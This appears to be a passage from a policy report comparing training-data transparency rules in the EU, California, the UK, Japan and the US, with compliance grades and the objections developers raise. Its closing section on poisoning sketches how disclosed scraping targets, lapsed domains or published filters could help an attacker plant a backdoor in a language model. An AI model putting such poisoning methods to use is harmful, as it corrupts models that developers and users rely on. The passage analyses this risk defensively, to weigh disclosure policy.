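In the first of the form's three parts, the provider identifies the model and any earlier model it modified, then ticks a size range for each type of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Apertus 1.5 and Inkling would fall in the same range, even though Inkling was trained on more than twice as much text. The provider also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the month it last collected data. It does not have to reveal the proportions of its sources, which Meta disclosed for the first Llama.

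The second part covers the sources, and the detail required depends on the type:

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licenses, and for what type of content (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
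| Web pages it scraped | Its crawlers' names, purposes and behavior, the dates, the kinds of sites, and a list of domains |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with its models or data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it |
| Anything else, such as books it scanned | A description in words |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. In Meta's 2023 report on the first Llama, book data, which included Books3, made up 85 of about 4,750 gigabytes, or 1.8%. Under the 3% rule, Meta could have described Books3 in general terms without naming it.

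For scraped pages, the provider lists the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. A provider that scraped a million domains would list 100,000 and omit the 900,000 that contributed least, which probably include most personal websites. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list names only domains, such as "example.com", so a writer whose blog shares a domain with thousands of others would learn only that the provider had scraped something from that domain.

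The domain list covers only pages that the provider scraped itself or paid someone to scrape. Common Crawl snapshots count as a public dataset, so a provider that trains on them gives a link and a general account of how it chose among the pages, but does not have to list any domains. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list, which would be a limited form of membership access.

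The Commission asks for little information about licensed data because rights holders already know about their own licenses. The limited disclosure does not help a publisher who wants to find out whether a rival got a deal.

For synthetic data, the provider names any model on the market that it used to generate the data, and gives information about any others, including its own unreleased models. It does not have to disclose the instructions given to those models or whether they shared starting weights with the new model, both of which can matter in subliminal learning. The form also doesn't clearly cover the attempts that a model generates during its own reinforcement learning, because the section on synthetic data covers the outputs of another model.

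In the third part, the provider describes how it removed illegal content and how it respected opt-outs. EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out by reserving that right. The provider doesn't have to explain filters it used to make the model more capable. It might not have to mention a filter like C4's either, because that filter targeted offensive pages, many of which were legal.

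While the Commission was preparing the form, Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, and the Mozilla Foundation proposed a more detailed one. In *Sufficiently detailed?* (2024), Warso, Gahntz and Keller argued that the summary should serve everyone with a legitimate interest in the data, including researchers and people whose personal information it contains, as well as copyright holders. They wanted more information about the individual datasets, the diversity of the data, and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. Readers of such a form would be more likely to learn of a filter like C4's.

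### Deadlines and enforcement in the EU

Since August 2, 2025, providers have had to publish the summary no later than the day they put a new model on the EU market. For models that were already on the market, they have until August 2, 2027. If some information about an older model can't be recovered, or would take disproportionate effort to recover, they may omit it but must explain why. A provider that keeps training a model on new data updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that becomes the provider of a model by modifying someone else's summarizes only the data it added and names the original model, so a reader may have to consult several summaries to learn what a model was trained on.

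Developers of open-source models must fill in the summary form even if they publish their whole corpus. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk, they don't have to give information to companies that build on it or keep technical documentation for regulators. This documentation, which regulators can request but the public can't, includes how the provider obtained and selected its data and how it checked them for bias.

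The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, demand corrections, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It will not check whether a provider trained on a particular work, so rights holders who want to know that must use mediation or the courts.

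The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This could matter more than the checks on the form, because an employee may know about a dataset that the provider left out. Staffing may limit what the office can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

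The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI models, contrasts the requests with the very cooperative supervision that came before. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published a summary of their training data or answered informal questions about copyright. Early that month, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had counted 39 summaries and estimated that 20 were missing. If a company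 ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for not answering.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, developers must post documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. This requirement covers systems released since January 1, 2022, and applies again whenever a developer substantially modifies one. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) point out in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that the law also applies to companies that fine-tune someone else's model.

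The documentation must contain a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve items:

1. their sources or owners
2. how they serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether they include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
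7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise changed them, and why
10. when the data were collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Half of AB 2013's items are yes-or-no questions, and developers of large models will give the same answer to some of them. Nearly any model trained on the open web has trained on copyrighted text, so a novelist learns almost nothing from a "yes" to the fifth item, on copyright. The first and sixth items are more useful because they partly describe the data's supply chain. The EU form asks for less about who owned the data, but it asks for a list of crawlers and scraped domains, which AB 2013 does not.

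How much developers must disclose depends on how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, an earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset. Legislators adopted the looser wording because they recognized that a developer's choice of datasets might be a trade secret. Some developers may argue that a single summary covering all their datasets is enough. The firm considers this arguably contrary to the law's text and purpose, since a bare list of sources would not show which owner supplied which dataset.

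*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* exempts systems whose only purpose is security and integrity, systems whose only purpose is operating aircraft, and systems developed for national security or defense that are available only to a federal body. It has no exemption for small companies or open-source developers.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Sharron and colleagues discuss possible enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general and some other public lawyers sue over unlawful business practices and seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. AB 2013 does not specify whether a missing document counts as one violation or many, so a developer's total penalty could range from trivial to serious. xAI has sued to block AB 2013.

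### The United Kingdom

British law does not require developers to disclose anything about their training data. In May 2025 Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, tried to change that. Her amendment, recorded in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), would have required ministers to present draft regulations within six months of publishing a report on copyright and AI. Parliament eventually required only the report and an economic assessment.

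The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on March 18, so her amendment would have set a deadline in September. In the consultation behind the report, over 90% of those who answered the question agreed that developers should disclose their sources. Most responses came from the creative industries, and many were based on template letters, so the figure does not represent the public. Respondents disagreed about how detailed the disclosure should be. The News Media Association wanted file names and digital identifiers for individual works, while technology companies preferred broader, voluntary disclosure.

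Some respondents suggested two tiers of disclosure. Developers would publish a list of sources and also answer rights holders' questions about particular works, much as organizations must now tell people what personal data they hold on them. The government did not adopt this or any other disclosure duty. It proposed to develop best practice on "input transparency" (disclosure of what went into a model) and to use the results to inform any future legislation. In the same report, it dropped its earlier preference for letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opts out.

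Less than two weeks earlier, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) had gone further. The committee wanted a statutory duty to disclose training data, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026), and more detail from developers than the EU's summaries contain, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026).

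*Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition on Parliament's website, asked for a law requiring developers to disclose copyrighted works in enough detail for creators to find their own. After the petition passed 10,000 signatures, the government replied on August 27, 2026, that it was still considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. It said this work would inform whether to introduce the duty Phelan proposed, but gave no date for a decision.

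### The European Parliament's proposal

On March 10, 2026, the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for much more detailed disclosure than the AI Act requires. Its resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls for an "itemised list" of every piece of copyrighted content that a developer trained on, wherever the training took place. The same would apply to content that AI systems retrieve while answering. The resolution is a request to the Commission and does not bind developers.

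Under the resolution, the list might go to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's Intellectual Property Office, which would tell rights holders which of their works a developer had used, including ones they had not thought to ask about. Members also suggested that rights holders could watermark their works, and that developers could leave the watermarks intact and provide tools to find them in the training data.

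The resolution also proposes a penalty that doesn't depend on a regulator. If a developer did not fully meet its transparency obligations, courts would presume that it had used the work in question. At present, an author has to show that a developer trained a model on her book, and membership tests are too weak to show this in most cases. The presumption would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which has the data, though proving that a work is absent is difficult.

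Parliament and the Commission also differ on trade secrets. Members of Parliament stated that merely identifying the third-party content a developer used does not reveal a trade secret under EU law, but the Commission designed its form partly to keep details about sources confidential.

The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) neither accepted nor rejected the itemized list. The Commission said it would monitor how the form works and explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rights holders get the information they need. It was also finishing a study of a registry where rights holders could record opt-outs using digital fingerprints of their works. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that the Commission began a consultation in May on whether rights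 holders have adequate access to information about training data. A targeted legislative proposal could follow in early 2027.

### Japan and the American bills

Japan's code of August 2026 is non-binding and carries no fines. The government's draft from December 2025 used a "comply or explain" approach, so a developer could decline to follow a provision if it publicly explained why. Under the draft, developers would publish an outline of their training data and crawlers. They would also tell a rights holder who was preparing legal action whether the data included content from particular web addresses.

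In the United States, some bills follow AB 2013, and others would let copyright owners ask about their own works. Like AB 2013, New York's proposed Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, introduced in 2025, would require developers to post documentation about their training data.

California's AB 412 would let owners of registered copyrights ask a developer whether it had trained on their works, and would require developers to keep the records needed to answer. The State Assembly passed the bill in June 2025, and the Senate then held it over to 2026. Limiting the right to registered works makes the developer's job easier, because registration gives each work a title and an owner to look up, but it would exclude creators who never register their photographs or blog posts.

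US Senator Peter Welch reintroduced the TRAIN Act in July 2025. It would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work request a subpoena from a federal court clerk. The developer would have to hand over copies of the training material or records that identify it. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work, a penalty much like the European Parliament's.

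### What an author could learn

A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book would get very different answers under these laws and proposals:

| Instrument | Status | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | In force | Perhaps that the developer scraped a website containing her book |
| California AB 2013 | In force | That the data include copyrighted works, and possibly who supplied them |
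| Japan's code, as drafted in 2025 | Voluntary | Whether the data include a web page she names, if she is preparing legal action |
| New York bill | Proposed | About the same as under AB 2013 |
| California AB 412 | Proposed | Whether the data include her book, if she registered it |
| TRAIN Act | Proposed | What the developer's records show about her book, through a subpoena |
| European Parliament's resolution | Request to the Commission | Whether the data include her book, from a list or a notice |

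The two laws in force require almost nothing beyond descriptions of training data. The proposals that go further would mostly provide membership access. The TRAIN Act could give a copyright owner partial access, since a developer might hand over copies of the material. None of these measures would require a developer to release a random sample or the full corpus, so none would make possible an audit like those of C4 and LAION-5B.

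Nearly all of these laws and proposals are mainly meant to address copyright. Some items in the two laws also serve privacy. AB 2013 covers personal information, and providers in the EU must reveal whether they trained on users' conversations. But a person can't find out from either law's disclosures whether a corpus contains her medical records. The European Commission also hopes the summaries will help researchers evaluate a model's limitations and risks, and help companies that build on a model judge whether its data are diverse enough. A list of languages and domains may help somewhat with that.

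Descriptions like these are of very little use for safety, because no summary of a corpus would reveal the few hundred documents that can plant a backdoor. The summaries could still help an investigator decide where to look, for example by showing that another company's model wrote much of the post-training data.

None of these laws or proposals requires developers to prove that a disclosure is complete. A law could at least require developers to publish a hash of the corpus before training, so that a court or regulator could check any data it later obtained against it.

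### Access to a model's internals

No training data law or proposal described here requires developers to disclose internal representations, but the AI Act lets regulators examine models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists access to models for evaluation among the powers that took effect in August. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the documents it has received are not enough. It can request access through a programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

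That wording seems broad enough to cover weights and activations, but it doesn't mention either. A provider might argue that an interface for submitting prompts is enough, which would leave the regulator with only black-box access. In a recital, which explains the law's purpose, the European Union (2024) added that the AI Office should be able to have independent experts evaluate models on its behalf. These could include researchers who know how to use probes or autoencoders.

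Euractiv reports that the Commission has also begun to ask how much access developers of the most advanced models voluntarily give outside evaluators. The office would learn from the answers what these evaluators can already see and whether it needs to request more access.

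## Compliance with disclosure rules and the objections to them

The EU began requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce the requirement, and the largest developers were slow to comply. In December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had each released new models with only a short passage about the data. All three had signed a code of practice that acknowledges the duty to publish the full summary.

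### Grading the first summaries

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), grades all five on 242 measures.

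Each measure covers one piece of information, so the provider's name and its contact details count separately. A measure scores 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient, and 0 if missing or unclear. Important measures carry more weight, and questions that don't apply to a model don't count against it. Scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency percentage, while accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness percentage. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores, so nobody has measured how closely two independent graders would agree.

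| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% | 97.14% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.02% | 71.11% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97% | 94.74% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.50% | 86.01% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% | 24.54% |

The Apertus team followed the form closely and filled in every field, marking those that did not apply. It lost a few points for irrelevant detail.

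Microsoft's document, titled "Data Summary", was in the online repository for Phi-4. Its layout resembled the EU form, but Microsoft had not labeled it as a public summary, and Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether the company intended it as one. They graded it because people looking for the summary would probably take it for one. The file scored 87.04% for transparency as a document, but 3.70% on public datasets and zero on scraped data. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The part on user data was missing. Since Microsoft may not have intended the file as the EU summary, the low scores may show only that it had not yet written one.

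These percentages measure how well a developer filled in the form. They don't show that the answers are true, because the graders did not compare them with the training data. Developers with simple data also have an easier task. The form requires little information about licensed data, for example. Bria AI reported training only on licensed data and got full marks for transparency in every part about data.

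### What the large developers have filed

By early August 2026, when enforcement began, all six of the missing developers had published at least one summary. Most of those graded by then earned about a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The grades came from the AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work.

By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, up from 39 in August, and 46 models without one, up from 20. The lab had graded 64 of the 80. In August it had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also graded summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

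| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | C+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
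| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI scored above C+ on either measure. The list of missing summaries includes four of IBM's Granite models, although IBM had the highest score in the 2025 transparency index. The AI Accountability Lab counts a summary as missing if it believes the law requires one and can't find it, so some may exist. In August the lab reported that it had found several summaries only by accident, and that OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with the model's documentation.

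The lab also reported that no developer had named any of its most heavily scraped domains, although the EU form requires a list of them. Many developers named Common Crawl without specifying which of its dated snapshots they used, so an outsider couldn't look up the pages. Some, including Mistral, did not give the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them. Other answers were too vague to check. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content.

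Some answers reveal little even when the form is properly completed. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compared eleven models and found that every developer ticked "publicly available datasets". SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, fell in the same size range for training text as Gemini 3 Pro. The answers about user data were more informative. OpenAI and Meta reported training on it, while the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 reported that they did not.

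The first disclosures under California's AB 2013 were also general. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's the most detailed of the three they examined. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, which includes the sentence "Datasets may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". A novelist can't tell from this whether Google used her book. OpenAI's description of its sources would tell a safety researcher little more. It mentions synthetic data but not which models generated it, and she would need to know that to look for traits that pass from one model to another.

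### Why disclosure rules fall short

Shen and colleagues attribute such results to three gaps. One is the specification gap, the difference between a rule's purpose and what it requires. A person who wants to know whether a corpus contains her personal information must be able to query it, and someone testing whether the data represent the whole population needs a random sample or the full corpus. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to provide any of these. For some goals, data may be the wrong thing to disclose. A developer can correct for an unbalanced corpus by giving some examples more weight, so a representative corpus is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

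There is a gap between what disclosure rules require and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American nutrition labels, which campaigners often cite as a model. When the Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, but the responsible agencies later stopped random testing. A laboratory can check a food label, but checking a claim about trillions of tokens may require access that no agency has. California's law names no agency to enforce it. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose itself cost them money, and they can't collect civil penalties. The gap is narrower in the EU, which has a standard form, a responsible office and large fines.

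Even accurate disclosures may not change what developers do, a problem called the impact gap. Customers who object to a developer's data can't easily switch if every good model was built from similar material. Developers can also protect themselves by over-reporting what their data contains. After the United States required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it because over-reporting was less risky for companies. Google's "may include" wording similarly protects the company whatever the corpus contains. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for the public. The AI Accountability Lab's grades are an example of such interpretation.

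Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even detailed lists of a dataset's contents would not be enough, because they hide the reasons for including things. Developers don't disclose how their crawlers discover pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Documentation written afterwards tends to make improvised decisions look like an orderly plan, so readers can't see that developers could have decided differently. Orr calls the current statements "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

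This argument is a good reason to disclose more than the contents of training data, but a weaker reason to withhold the contents. Google explained why it filtered C4, but only an audit of the text revealed the filtering's unintended effect on African American English. Projects such as Marin, which publishes its plans and results as it trains, come closest to disclosing both the data and the reasons behind it.

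### How far the objections reach

Opponents of disclosure rules often object to "transparency" in general, but their arguments depend on what the developer has to show and to whom:

| Objection | Public summary | Publishing the full corpus | Confidential inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Weak if the summary is general | Strong | Moderate, since the inspector could leak them |
| Compelled speech | Applies | Applies | Weaker, since the developer makes no public statement |
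| Copyright suits | Applies if the summary names sources | Strong | Depends on whom the inspector may tell |
| Personal data | Hardly applies | Strong | Limited to what the inspector sees |
| Cost | Low | Moderate, mostly for checking and cleaning | High if the inspector reruns training |
| Poisoning and misuse | Slight | Moderate | Slight |

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block AB 2013 three days before the law took effect. In its motion, xAI argued that the law is too vague to be valid at all, and that in xAI's case it compels speech and takes the company's property, namely its trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

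The speech argument could have the widest consequences. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and fits that purpose closely. California regards the summaries as factual information about a product, which a state can more easily require companies to disclose. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which also require AI companies to disclose information.

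On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. He applied an intermediate test, under which a law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. According to an excerpt from his order published in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, he declined to use a more lenient test because the Supreme Court has seldom used it outside cases about rules on misleading advertising.

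Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. But he also wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). A possibility was not enough, because a court grants this kind of order only if the company is likely to win.

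The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, so developers still had to comply. The appeal concerns only whether to temporarily suspend the law, and a decision may leave the constitutional questions open.

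California's main reply is that xAI hasn't identified any trade secret it would have to publish. xAI answers that even a partial account could show rivals what to collect. The summary it has posted names only broad groups of sources, such as public internet data. California also argues that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. The state's two arguments are hard to combine, because a summary too general to help rivals may not help customers either. The disclosures so far support the argument about trade secrets much better than the one about customers.

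Open Future argues that even complete EU summaries would reveal no trade secrets, because all the major developers pre-train on nearly the same public data. This argument is weaker for post-training, where companies buy private datasets that their rivals may not have. CAIDP objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming ownership of personal data and copyrighted works that it got from other people. But the law can protect a careful selection of public material as a trade secret, so this objection is stronger against hiding where data came from than against hiding how a company chose and mixed it.

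Free-speech advocates also disagree about the free-speech argument. The Knight Institute, which defends the First Amendment in court, supports California. In its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that AI companies have a monopoly on information about systems that increasingly shape online life, and that transparency laws can break it.

### Exposure to copyright suits

A developer that names a pirated collection in a summary gives authors evidence for a lawsuit. Shen and colleagues note that developers may therefore rationally choose to break a disclosure law. A violation of AB 2013 might cost $2,500, whereas US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each registered work that a company willfully infringes. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

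One reply is that the risk of liability is a poor reason to hide the evidence. A developer loses little by disclosing training that courts find lawful, and authors deserve a remedy if courts find it unlawful. Developers can fairly answer that the law is unsettled, and that a company that discloses will pay to defend lawsuits that its secretive rivals avoid. But that disadvantage is a reason to enforce the same rule against everyone. The objection is stronger against full publication, because posting a corpus online distributes copies of the works in it, which could infringe copyright even if training on them did not.

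A court can order a developer to disclose training data it has kept secret, but the court has the same difficulty as an auditor in checking that nothing is missing. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

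### Personal data

A corpus of web pages contains names, addresses and medical details, often posted by someone other than the person they describe. Publishing the corpus makes these details easier to find, even if most of the pages were already public, because it gathers scattered pages in one searchable place. It also preserves pages that their owners have since deleted. A publisher that later withdraws the corpus cannot retrieve copies that other people have downloaded, as LAION found when it withdrew its list of images.

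A summary avoids this problem because it describes kinds of data instead of reproducing them. Answering questions about individual documents can compromise privacy, but Shen and colleagues consider such answers necessary for people who want to know whether a developer used their information. If anyone could ask, an employer could submit a job applicant's details and find out whether she was in a collection of patient records. The developer would have to confirm that people were asking only about themselves, or let a trusted intermediary ask for them.

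### Cost to small developers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed California's AB 412 because of its cost. In *California's A.B. 412*, Mullin (2025) wrote that the bill would require developers to track and disclose every registered copyrighted work they train on. He called this "an impossible standard" that could crush startups and entrench the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and record-keeping. Compliance is difficult because web pages don't come with registration numbers, and a corpus can contain thousands of unlabeled excerpts from the same book.

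In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz respond to the complaint about the cost of the EU summary. They argue that well-funded companies should be able to produce these summaries, since small open-source teams wrote the best ones. This answers the objection to summaries but not Mullin's objection, because none of those teams had to list individual works.

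A less burdensome rule might let an author submit her text and have the developer search the training data for it, using an index like infini-gram's. The search would miss paraphrases, but a small developer would not have to identify every work in advance.

### Poisoning and misuse

Disclosure could help someone who wants to corrupt a model. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and an attacker who knew which websites a developer scrapes would know where to put such documents. If the developer published a list of links, the attacker could also buy a lapsed domain and replace the images or text it hosted. Publishing a hash of each item along with its link would let people who download the item detect the change.

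The data-poisoning objection is weak when applied to a summary. The summary describes data that the developer has already collected, so it can help an attacker only with later models. If Open Future is right that developers pre-train on nearly everything public, an attacker doesn't need the summary and can post documents online and wait for developers to collect them. Secrecy also prevents people outside the company from searching the corpus for planted text.

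The risk is greater when a developer publishes its filters and what they removed. An attacker could test documents against a published filter until they passed. If the filter was meant to remove instructions for making weapons, the discarded pages would be a collection of those instructions. But auditors need these pages to determine whom the filter has affected, so confidential inspection has a clear advantage over publication for this material.
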